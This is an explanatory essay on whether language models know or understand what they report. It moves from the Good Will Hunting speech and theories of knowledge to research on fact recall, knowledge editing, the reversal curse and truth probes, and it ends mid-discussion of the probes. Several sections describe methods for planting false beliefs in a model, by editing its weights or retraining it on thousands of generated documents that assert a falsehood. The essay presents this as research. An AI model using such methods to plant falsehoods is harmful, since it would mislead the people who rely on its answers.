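# Whether language models know or understand what they report, and why people say that they do

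## The claim, and the different things "know" can mean

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of human writing to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer questions about Renaissance painting, grief, tax law and almost anything else, and many of their answers are right. Philosophers, computer scientists and ordinary users disagree about whether a model therefore knows or understands what it reports. Some of that disagreement is about how the models work, and much of it is about the word "know", which English speakers use for several different things.

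A speech in the film *Good Will Hunting* (1997) is one popular way of expressing the doubt. Will Hunting, a self-taught young genius who has read a great deal but never left Boston, sees a painting by his new therapist, Sean Maguire, and draws harsh conclusions about Sean's life from it. Sean replies at their next session, in a speech that The Independent's *Watch Robin Williams in Good Will Hunting bench scene* gives in full. He supposes that Will could recite every art book ever written and would have plenty to say about Michelangelo and the pope, but could not say "what it smells like in the Sistine Chapel", because he has never stood in it. Will would quote Shakespeare if asked about war and a sonnet if asked about love, but he has never spent two months of nights in a hospital room holding a woman's hand. Sean applies the same standard to himself. He has read *Oliver Twist*, but he doesn't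 think it taught him what Will's life as an orphan was like.

Several writers on AI have used the speech. Josh Tyson, in UX Magazine, calls language models "Good Will Huntings", full of summaries of what people have put online, and repeats Sean's complaint that he can't learn anything from Will that he couldn't read in a book. The newsletter VeryGoodCopy compares AI to Will's brain, which is excellent at recall but poor at being personal or vulnerable. In *The best response to AI slop, infinite advice, and online noise*, Acunzo calls Will "the human equivalent of ChatGPT".

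The claim behind these essays is that reporting what others say about X is not knowing X. On a modest reading, this means that being able to report something is not enough for knowing it. That is surely right, since a voice recorder left running in the chapel can play back the guide's whole lecture, and nobody thinks the recorder knows any art history. On a more ambitious reading, it means that anyone or anything whose only access to X is through other people's reports does not know X. This is much harder to believe, because it implies that no living person knows who painted the ceiling. Nobody alive watched Michelangelo paint, and historians rely on letters, payment records and early biographies, which are reports too.

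Sean does not hold the ambitious view. He tells Will, "Michelangelo, you know a lot about him," and he is sincere about the facts. He thinks Will lacks something else, and the essays that apply his speech to AI disagree about what that is and about whether machines have knowledge. Acunzo says of AI, "It knows", but adds that it does not feel or experience. Tyson grants AI less. He writes of a model's "limited understanding" of how a business works, and he quotes his co-author Robb Wilson, a software executive, who holds that a company's documents and data are not yet knowledge.

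The speech also suggests that it is hard to tell from words alone whether someone has lived through what they describe. Matt Damon and Ben Affleck wrote the film in their twenties, before either had married, yet audiences found Sean believable as a widower.

The suspicion of book learning is far older than the film. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) traces a related idea through Aristotle ("The soul never thinks without an image"), Aquinas and Hume, who all tied thinking to the senses. Their thesis is stronger than Sean's. If thought itself needs the senses, a system without senses has no thoughts about the Sistine Chapel, and the question of whether it knows anything about the place does not arise.

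### What a language model is

Language models do not look something up and read it out as a clerk would, although the word "reporting" suggests that they do.

A language model is an artificial neural network. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes such a network as layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. The network's abilities come from the values of its weights, not from rules about Michelangelo that someone wrote into the program.

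The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for example, the token "be" should get a high probability. To write a whole answer, the program repeatedly picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back into the network. Before assigning probabilities, the network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and adjusts it based on the surrounding tokens. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* (2026) illustrates the adjustment with the word "bank", which the network treats differently when a fisherman sits on a bank than when a customer enters one.

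The weights come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over trillions of words from websites, books and articles. At each point the network predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The result is called a base model. It continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well produce three more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Nothing in pretraining rewards truth as such, so if people usually follow a certain phrase with a falsehood, the network is trained to predict the falsehood.

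Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. The developer trains it on selected prompts with good responses, so that it learns the form of a conversation. People then rank alternative answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they preferred, aiming to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Accuracy does affect the training at this stage, but through what the rankers can recognise as accurate.

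The chatbots of late 2026 accept photographs and sound as well as writing, search the web, run code and operate other software, so two parts of Sean's comparison are out of date. A chatbot can now take in a photograph of the ceiling as well as a description, although somebody else was there to take the picture. And when a chatbot searches the web before answering, it may be passing on a page it retrieved a second earlier. That is closer to a tourist reading aloud from a guidebook than to one who remembers it. One might say that the tourist who remembers the guidebook knows the facts in it, but hesitate to say the same of the tourist who is reading aloud.

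Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a network trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and therefore knows nothing. They find two mistakes in it. It leaves out post-training, which optimises the model for things other than predicting the next token. It also confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Natural selection shaped human beings for reproduction, but it does not follow that a person doing algebra is just reproducing. Rejecting the inference does not show that a model knows anything. To find out, someone has to examine the trained model.

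A model is also not a giant lookup table. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by searching a database of every possible exchange and returning the matching reply. Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. The sceptic's better argument is that a model blends familiar examples and goes wrong when a task differs too much from them. This argument is supported by the fact that small changes of wording can make a model fail at a problem it had seemed to master.

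Describing a model as "reporting what others say" is sometimes too generous. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun asked ChatGPT about the scene in *Good Will Hunting* with the Hitler reference. The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT made up a vivid, plausible one rather than repeating anyone's account. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

### Five things a critic might be denying

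When someone says that a chatbot does not really know about the Sistine Chapel, they may have any of five things in mind.

The plainest kind of knowledge is propositional knowledge, which means knowing a fact, such as *that* Michelangelo painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel or *that* the chapel is in the Vatican. Sean accepts that Will has this kind of knowledge.

Knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. The distinction comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) take it up in their review of philosophers' definitions of knowledge, written with language models in mind. A person can read every manual on fresco and still be unable to paint one. If machines have know-how, it is most likely in language. Given "The keys to the cabinet", good models give a higher probability to "are" than to "is", even though the singular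 "cabinet" comes right before the verb. In one line of work that Millière and Buckner discuss, researchers trained models only on text in which subject and verb were adjacent, and the models still got the agreement right when many words separated the two. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when something inside it plays the causal role that the rule describes, whether or not the system can state the rule.

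Another sense of "know" is acquaintance, which means knowing a thing by direct experience. French uses *connaître* for this and *savoir* for other kinds of knowing, while English uses "know" for both. A person who "knows Rome" in this sense has been there. Someone who has only read about the chapel is not acquainted with it.

Knowing what an experience is like is similar to acquaintance, and people often confuse the two, but a person can have either without the other. A baby carried through the Sistine Chapel has been in the room but will grow up with no idea what it is like to look up at that ceiling. A traveller who has never been there but has stood under a dozen other great painted vaults may have a fairly good idea. Philosophers dispute whether knowing what an experience is like is knowledge of extra facts, an ability, or something else. Whichever it is, the smell of the chapel and the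 nights in the hospital are examples of this kind of knowing.

The last sense is understanding, which means grasping how the facts about a subject fit together well enough to explain them, apply them and extend them to new cases. Someone who has memorised the guide's lecture can say which panel shows the Creation of Adam, but may not be able to explain why the figures grow larger towards the altar. Understanding does not require having been there. A guard who has spent twenty years beneath the ceiling knows how the chapel smells, but a scholar who has worked all her life from photographs and documents may understand the ceiling far better.

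The sentences "Michelangelo painted the Sistine ceiling" and "The ceiling is overwhelming when you stand under it" make the differences easier to remember. A chatbot will readily produce both, and it learned to do so from what people wrote.

Visiting Rome does not help anyone learn whether the first sentence is true. A visitor who had never heard of Michelangelo could not tell who painted the ceiling by looking at it, but could find out by reading. If a chatbot does not know this fact, the reason cannot be that it has never been to Rome.

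The second sentence partly states an ordinary fact about people, that those who stand under the ceiling tend to find it overwhelming. One can learn that fact from what they write, just as one can learn who the painter was. But a friend back from Rome who says the same sentence is usually also speaking from experience, and she knows the feeling that "overwhelming" describes. Sean's point is about that knowledge from experience, and it applies whether the one repeating the sentence is a chatbot or a well-read young man from Boston.

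### Knowing a fact: the classical analysis

Of the five, knowing a fact is the one that philosophers have tried hardest to define. The traditional definition says that a person S knows that p if, and only if, three conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. S is justified in believing that p.

The first condition means that nobody knows that Raphael painted the Sistine ceiling, however sure they feel, because he did not. The second rules out someone who has read the right answer but does not believe it. The third excludes lucky guesses. A quiz contestant who picks "Michelangelo" at random and becomes convinced of it has a true belief, but lacks something, such as evidence or a reliable source, that would make the belief more than luck.

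In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that the three conditions are not enough for knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he hasn't counted them. His conclusion was true, he believed it, and he had good reasons for it. Yet almost everyone who hears the story agrees that he did not know it, because his reasons were about Jones and led him to the truth only by accident.

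Gettier's case shows that truth, belief and justification are not together enough for knowledge, though it leaves open whether each is necessary. Philosophers have never agreed on what to add, so there is no finished definition to test a machine against. The three conditions still show where people disagree about the Michelangelo sentence. The sentence is true, but it is far less obvious that a network has beliefs, or that training on other people's writing could justify them. In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) ask whether models can meet the classical definition and, if not, whether some other form of knowledge might suit them better. The philosopher L.A. Paul has her own account of machine knowledge.

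### Knowing, and being said to know

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists, asking which definitions of knowledge they preferred and whether language models can be said to know anything. The answers show what the respondents think, but they cannot settle whether the models know anything.

Whether a model knows something is a separate question from whether people say or judge that it does. Philosophers call saying or judging this knowledge ascription. People might keep saying "it knows" of a machine that knows nothing, out of habit or because its prose is so fluent, and they might deny that a machine knows something when it does. Researchers investigate the first question by testing the model and looking inside it, and the second by studying the people who make the ascriptions.

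On the second matter, Shanahan (2022) warns in *Talking About Large Language Models* that people naturally tend to describe these systems with words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks", and that they will more easily overestimate how human-like the systems are as the systems get better at mimicking human language. The choice of verb also matters in practice. A user who says "the chatbot knows the chapel closes at six" endorses the closing time, because nobody can know what is false, while a user who says "the chatbot says the chapel closes at six" only reports the chatbot's answer.

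Even people who have thought about the matter waver. Acunzo writes of AI that "It knows", but a few paragraphs later describes a software tool that can tell you things it "knows", this time with the word in quotation marks.

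## How a model stores and retrieves the facts it reports

### What a question to a model asks

Suppose someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and a language model continues with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan thinks that in an important sense the person has asked which words are most likely to come next, given how words are distributed in the vast body of published text, even though they seem to have asked who first walked on the Moon. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions. "Little star" is likewise a likely continuation of "Twinkle twinkle", as is "the Shire" after a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went once the ring was destroyed. These cases are very different to a reader, since Armstrong was a real man, Frodo is a character in a novel, and the little star is hardly a character, but the network does the same thing in each.

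Shanahan then imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Alice asks BOT, a simple chatbot built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Bob is trying to tell Alice something, and he could consult a map if she doubted him. BOT has no such intention and no means of checking. Even if BOT's network knows which words tend to follow which, Shanahan says, knowing which word usually completes a sentence about Rwanda's neighbours is different from knowing where Burundi lies. In the same way, a person can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" in the nursery rhyme, even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

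The joke shows that these are two different things to know, but not that a network trained on one has nothing inside it corresponding to the other. Shanahan accepts that a network "encodes" or "stores" knowledge, because people say the same of encyclopedias, but he thinks anyone who says Wikipedia *knew* where Burundi was is speaking figuratively.

Other researchers reply that Shanahan says too little about the network. Millière and Buckner make this reply when they describe the redescription fallacy, although they allow that the training data and the objective can limit what a network can learn. Van Dijk and three colleagues published another reply in 2023, which is reprinted in van Dijk's Leiden doctoral thesis, *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (2025). Their example is "The capital city of the Netherlands is". As a network gets better at continuing such sentences, it develops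 ways of representing them that nobody explicitly trained it to have. It can treat "of the Netherlands" as a phrase that narrows down "the capital city", and its vectors for "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam" probably stand in some regular geometric relation. Van Dijk and his colleagues concede that a given network may not handle the sentence this way, and that none of this requires it to "really" know anything.

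Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, also objected to Shanahan's wording. Shanahan answered his critics in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), where he regrets some of his sentences and denies having held that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor. He says that he was asking when a word such as "belief" is appropriate, and that it becomes more appropriate as a system gains ways of finding things out. A simple chatbot cannot check whether a nearby pot is full of water. One that takes in images, retrieves web pages or steers a robot is more like the creatures that people invented the word to describe. By that standard, "belief" is considerably more appropriate for the chatbots of late 2026 than for BOT, whatever tests for belief may reveal about them.

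The two sides are closer than they first appear. Both agree that something in the network encodes facts, and they could do so without knowing how a network produces "Burundi" from "Rwanda".

### From "The Sistine ceiling" to "Michelangelo"

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of network built as a stack of layers. Each token has its own vector, and every layer adds two things to it:

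xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here xₗ is the token's vector after layer l. The term aₗ comes from the attention part of the layer, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. Attention has many "heads" that run in parallel, each with its own weights. The term mₗ comes from a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one token's vector at a time. After the final layer, the program converts the last token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

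Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how facts move through this stack. They used GPT-2 and GPT-J, two models that are small by today's standards. For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and blocked parts of the computation to see which ones the answer depended on.

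On their account, a program given "The Sistine ceiling was painted by" first splits the text into tokens. The vector for "ceiling" starts out the same as it would in a sentence about plasterboard. Attention then brings in "Sistine", and the MLPs in the early layers add associations with that particular ceiling, perhaps "Vatican", "fresco" and "Michelangelo". In the experiment, the vector at the end of the name "Joe Montana" came to encode "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". A token can draw only on tokens that precede it, so the network assembles the associations with the ceiling without any influence from "was painted by", the words that specify which fact is needed.

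The vector for the last token, "by", meanwhile comes to encode that the sentence is about who painted something. In higher layers, attention heads use this to extract the painter's name from the enriched vector for "ceiling". The final layer then produces a high probability for "Michelangelo", or for its first few letters if the name spans several tokens.

Geva and colleagues measured each step. When they prevented the last token from drawing on the subject of the sentence in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35 to 45%, at earlier layers, so they concluded that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject. To measure enrichment, they listed the fifty words that the subject's vector most strongly encoded and calculated what share occurred in Wikipedia passages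 about that subject, leaving out common words. By the upper layers the share was close to 50%. For the average of the subject's starting vectors, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Appearing in a Wikipedia passage about a subject is a crude test of whether a word is one of its attributes, but the rise is large.

The last step involves more than a single lookup. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined prompts about which sport an athlete plays and found that several kinds of attention head contribute to the answer at once. Some heads attend to the athlete's name and bring up facts about that athlete, including irrelevant ones. Others attend to the relation, here "plays the sport of", and do not favour the right sport over the wrong ones. A mixed group attends to both. The network adds up these contributions, and the right answer scores highest because several of them support it. For the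 ceiling, one set of heads would favour "Michelangelo" along with "Rome", another would favour painters in general, and only "Michelangelo" would gain from both. This could explain how a model might go wrong about an obscure chapel. With little stored under the chapel's name, the general push towards painters remains, and the model produces the name of a plausible painter.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

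If a network stores a fact somewhere, it should be possible to change it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to do this, starting with a search for where facts are stored. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its internal activity. They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored the original activity at a single point, to measure how much of the lost probability this recovered. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token the MLPs mattered far more than attention did.

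They concluded that a middle-layer MLP works like a memory with keys and values. The key is a vector that stands for the subject, and the value is a vector that carries what the network has stored about it. Editing a fact then means changing a matrix of weights, W, so that an old key k* yields a new value v*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer usually receives, and using it keeps changes to other memories small. The vector Λ is proportional to the difference between the value the researchers want and the value W currently returns. They called the method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing.

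Budding explains the method with an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. She also describes a version that changes it to Berlin, after which the model writes that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the Tower, even though the edit didn't mention the Gate.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on thousands of false statements. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. They also checked that an edit about one subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, had not changed the answers for neighbouring subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris, for which the old answer was still right. The right answer was the more probable one in 75.4% of these cases, against 78.1% before any editing. After ordinary retraining on the new statement, the figure was only 40.4%. When the researchers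 changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, but it still gave physics as Robert Millikan's field.

The claim about the vaccine is a warning as well as a success, because it is a new falsehood that nobody supplied. The edit also gives some support to Shanahan's argument that what happens inside the network cannot, by itself, be sensitive to whether its words are true. After the edit, the same machinery that had produced "Paris" produces "Rome" just as smoothly.

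Later work found limits to these results. Budding reports that when Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2023, they could edit facts equally well at layers other than those the tracing had identified. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored at that spot. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy and give the Tiber as the nearest river. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a set of tests for such consequences and found that the leading editing methods often failed to produce them.

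In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared editing a model's weights directly with a much more extensive intervention, retraining the model on generated documents. They had one model write 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all took a false claim for granted. They then trained another model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, on these documents and as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the retrained model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out.

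The retrained models usually used the false claim in such answers. Models with directly edited weights mostly did not, although the researchers had broken each story into many single-sentence edits to give the method a fair chance. Retraining had limits too. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

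A single edit changes what the network produces when a prompt mentions a certain subject, in almost any wording, but leaves much of what follows from the fact unchanged. Training on thousands of documents changes more of what follows. Some of this wider effect may come from the documents' content, since Slocum and colleagues based them on a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, including its implications. The estimates of oven wear are harder to explain this way.

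### The reversal curse

Meng and colleagues also noticed that the network in their experiments stored "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and that changing both took two edits.

Lukas Berglund and colleagues found the same split in ordinary training and named it the reversal curse. A model that learns "A is B" often fails to produce A when asked about B. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) repeats the standard example, in which a model trained on the fact that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer often cannot say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. "A is B" is shorthand, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the test more carefully. If training presents a fact in the form A–R–B, where R is a relation such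 as "has as mother", the test is whether the model can get from B to A by the inverse of R. Simply swapping the two names may produce a sentence that doesn't follow from the original.

The reversal curse shows up with facts that people nearly always state in the same order. Asking about the Sistine ceiling would not reveal it, because people have often written both "the ceiling was painted by Michelangelo" and "Michelangelo painted the ceiling", so a model learns each order separately.

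Models trained in the standard way still fail to reverse facts they have seen in only one direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, taught models invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'". The models saw many facts in both directions, so they could have learned that such relations can be reversed. They saw the remaining facts only in the forward direction. When asked for the reverse of those facts, models trained on next-token prediction scored close to 0%.

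Networks answer reverse questions much better when they are trained to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, including the beginning. On facts about fictional celebrities, a network trained this way answered 86.4% of the reverse questions correctly, and an ordinary language model given extra training of a similar kind answered 45.0%. But when the researchers never hid the first-named item, accuracy fell back to 0%. The networks could produce A from B only if their training had required them to predict A.

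Coda-Forno and colleagues then tested whether the repaired networks now stored one fact that could be read in either direction, and found little sign of it. The internal activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that detect information in a network's internal activity, to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. Depending on the training method, the probes could not distinguish this step from a step to an unrelated fact or to another fact about the same subject. The networks seem to have stored the reverse as a separate fact. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the probes would have missed any connection that isn't linear.

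Other remedies take fewer resources. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, adjusted the training data for a model with one billion parameters and raised its success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) argues, from experiments with controlled training data, that models fail at reversed questions because they learn and produce text from left to right, not because they don't grasp that being someone's mother implies having a child. The failures largely vanished once training included both orders. The models had learned what the inverse relations mean but couldn't retrieve the name. Models also handle facts much more flexibly when the facts are in the prompt than when they have to come from the weights, so a model should have no trouble naming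 Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if the user pastes in a sentence that says whose mother she is.

### Recalling an answer and reading it off the page

A model's reply about the Sistine Chapel may draw on information stored in its weights during training or on a document in the prompt, and the wording can be identical in both cases.

When a model has to answer from its weights, its response depends partly on whether the name in the question is familiar. In 2025, interpretability researchers at Anthropic described a signal for this familiarity in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The activity that leads the model to refuse to answer is on by default, and recognising a well-known name suppresses it. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name with no famous bearer. When the researchers artificially switched on the activity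 for known names, the model made up an answer about Batkin. Because the signal responds to the name and not the particular fact, a model may recognise a name, have nothing stored on the point in question, and answer anyway.

A model's internal activity also differs depending on whether it recalls a fact or reads it in the prompt. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) surveys work that found separate attention heads for the two jobs, "memory heads" and "in-context heads". Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tested whether a probe could detect which source had supplied an answer. They used passages from Wikipedia and three models with seven or eight billion parameters. If a model could produce a name, such as that of a town, without seeing the passage, they deleted the name from the passage so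 that the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in for the model to read. A linear probe on the model's internal activity separated the two cases with an F1 score of up to 0.96, where 1 means perfect accuracy.

Wording might explain some of this, because well-known names tend to occur in more general passages. But classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67. The probe also transferred to two other sets of questions, where it was right 92 to 99% of the time. It did worse, at 0.724, when the researchers put the correct answer in a passage about something else. The error rate rose by up to about 70% when a model used an irrelevant passage instead of its memory, and by about 30% when it used its memory although the answer was in the passage. Many answers from the right source were also wrong.

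Researchers can tell the sources apart with a probe, but that doesn't mean the model can. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked models directly. Given a document stating that the capital of France is Tokyo and an instruction to rely on relevant documents, a model answers "Tokyo" and, when asked for its source, replies "context". Given a sentence about snow instead, it answers "Paris" and replies "knowledge". The model may arrive at this reply by checking whether the answer is in the document.

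The researchers could test that because a transformer keeps a cache of vectors for the tokens it has already processed and uses it when processing later ones. After the model had answered, but before they asked about the source, they removed the cached document or swapped it for another. In all four models, the reply about the source never changed. They then left the document alone and replaced the cached vectors for the question and answer with those from a run with the same words but a different source, and the reply changed every time. The model was evidently relying on something stored in the cache when it produced the answer.

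This is closer to remembering where one learned something than most people would have predicted, but it doesn't show that models are reliable about their sources. Afendulev and colleagues analysed only runs in which the model's answer and its reply about the source were both as expected before any tampering. They used simple facts and one wording of the source question. They also can't tell whether the trace records which source the model used or only that a relevant document was available. For example, when the document says that the capital of France is Paris, the model replies "context", though it might well have recalled the answer instead.

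### Tacit knowledge and the common cause

Budding argues that if something inside a network leads from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris", it can count as tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense. Davies placed tacit knowledge between two extremes. One is an expert system whose rules are written out in a database, where a programmer can read them. The other is a system that merely behaves as a rule describes. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may fit both a rule about ear shape and a rule about pupil shape, and its success doesn't show which rule it follows, if either.

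Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. First, the inputs and outputs must mean something, a condition sentences easily meet. Second, inputs that are alike in meaning must share some property that sends them along the same path. Third, where several transitions from input to output form a pattern, a single component must be responsible for all of them. Davies calls this third condition causal systematicity, and it is the important one. Budding illustrates it with two imaginary networks that both answer "Paris" to a range of questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. One has memorised each question with its answer. In the other, a common cause produces all the answers. The two behave the same until someone intervenes. Changing one memorised pair affects only that pair, while changing the common cause affects every answer that depends on it.

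Davies himself thought that neural networks would fail. A network's activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from its activity for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee", so he saw no shared property that could guide how the network processes both. Budding replies that the two need only be similar. A language model gives words with related meanings similar vectors, and she thinks that is enough for the model to process them in the same way.

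Her evidence for a common cause is the editing work of Meng and colleagues. A single edit changed the answers to many rewordings and left most neighbouring facts alone, as expected if those answers share a cause. She calls this evidence preliminary. The scores were below 100%, the models were early ones, and Hase's results cast doubt on whether Meng and colleagues had found the right component.

The edit itself may have created a common cause where there had been none, because the researchers chose the new value so that it would produce the new answer whenever the subject's name came up. But Geva and colleagues, who did not edit the model, also found that the answer depends on an enriched vector at the end of the subject's name, which the network builds before it processes the words that follow. Different questions that begin with the same name would therefore use the same vector. For rewordings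 of this kind, the condition of a common cause looks fairly well supported, even if the cause is spread over several layers and many attention heads.

But the result of applying Davies's condition depends on which sentences one groups into a pattern. People who know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can usually also mention the Tower when asked what there is to see in Paris, and can work out that visiting it means travelling to France. If the pattern includes questions asked in the reverse direction, the reversal experiments count against a common cause. This holds even for networks whose training removed the reversal failure, since Coda-Forno and colleagues found what look like two entries in those networks. If the pattern includes the consequences of the fact, the failures that Cohen and colleagues recorded also count against a common cause. However, the models that Slocum and colleagues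 retrained on thousands of documents suggest that a common cause, or a good substitute for one, can develop when the training is rich enough.

The thing that most clearly passes the test is therefore smaller than a fact in the ordinary sense. It is more like an entry under a name, which the network can reach through almost any wording that starts from that name. Budding does not claim that such an entry amounts to knowledge in any stronger sense. She notes that, on a common view, knowing what the capital of France is requires some concept of France and of a capital, and she leaves open whether a language model has either.

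## Whether a model meets the conditions for knowing a fact

The classical definition of knowledge requires truth, belief and justification. Truth is the easiest condition for a model to meet, because "Michelangelo painted the Sistine ceiling" is true whether a chatbot or an art historian says it. It is harder to establish that a model has belief and justification, or that it isn't right by luck, which Gettier showed can prevent even a justified true belief from being knowledge. A network that stores "Michelangelo" under "Sistine ceiling" has something in common with a person who believes the claim, but storing the association isn't enough for belief, since a library's card catalogue stores it too and nobody thinks a catalogue has beliefs.

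### Four criteria for a belief

One way to find out what people believe without taking their word for it is to offer them a bet. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this won't work on a language model, which can't collect winnings and might not care about money. But researchers can read every number inside a network, change any of them and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning some way in which it marks a sentence as true or false and then uses the mark to work out what to write.

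They propose four criteria for such a representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A model can meet each of these to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the marks should mostly be right on questions where one would expect the model to do well. People credit a system with beliefs to explain its success, and marks no better than chance would not explain it. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled matters, where true statements tend to have other properties in common. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also easy to confirm online and accepted by most Westerners. A detector trained on such sentences could have learned to detect any of these properties.

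Coherence means that the marks should fit together. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup". If the marks come in degrees, they should obey the laws of probability, so that for any claim A:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

Researchers can test a model for coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer's confidence that it is even and confidence that it is odd must add up to one. Coherence alone is too weak a test, though, because what most Westerners believe may also be fairly coherent, and a complete description of an imaginary world is coherent too.

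Uniformity means that the model should represent truth in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is partly for the researchers' benefit, because a detector that works only on cities can't be used to study a model's beliefs about anything else. It is the least convincing of the four criteria as a condition on belief, because a creature that represented truth differently for each subject would be harder to study but might still have beliefs.

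The condition of use requires that the marks affect what the model writes. In one of their imaginary examples, a user is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then find the model's internal activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry", push it towards the pattern for false sentences, and ask again. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on that representation.

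Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have nothing of the kind. They think it would not be very useful, in that case, to say that models have beliefs.

### Probes that fell for the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that probes could detect from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt this method on a larger model, Meta's LLaMA with 33 billion parameters. Each probe was a small neural network that received only a single vector from a late layer and returned a number between 0 and 1. They trained the probes on true and false statements about several subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and tested them on a subject left out of training. When that subject was scientific facts, the probes were right 81 to 83% of the time, depending on the layer.

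The researchers then negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the new statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The probes scored 37 to 41%. On negated statements about companies they scored 43, 46 and 56%, so five of the six scores were below chance.

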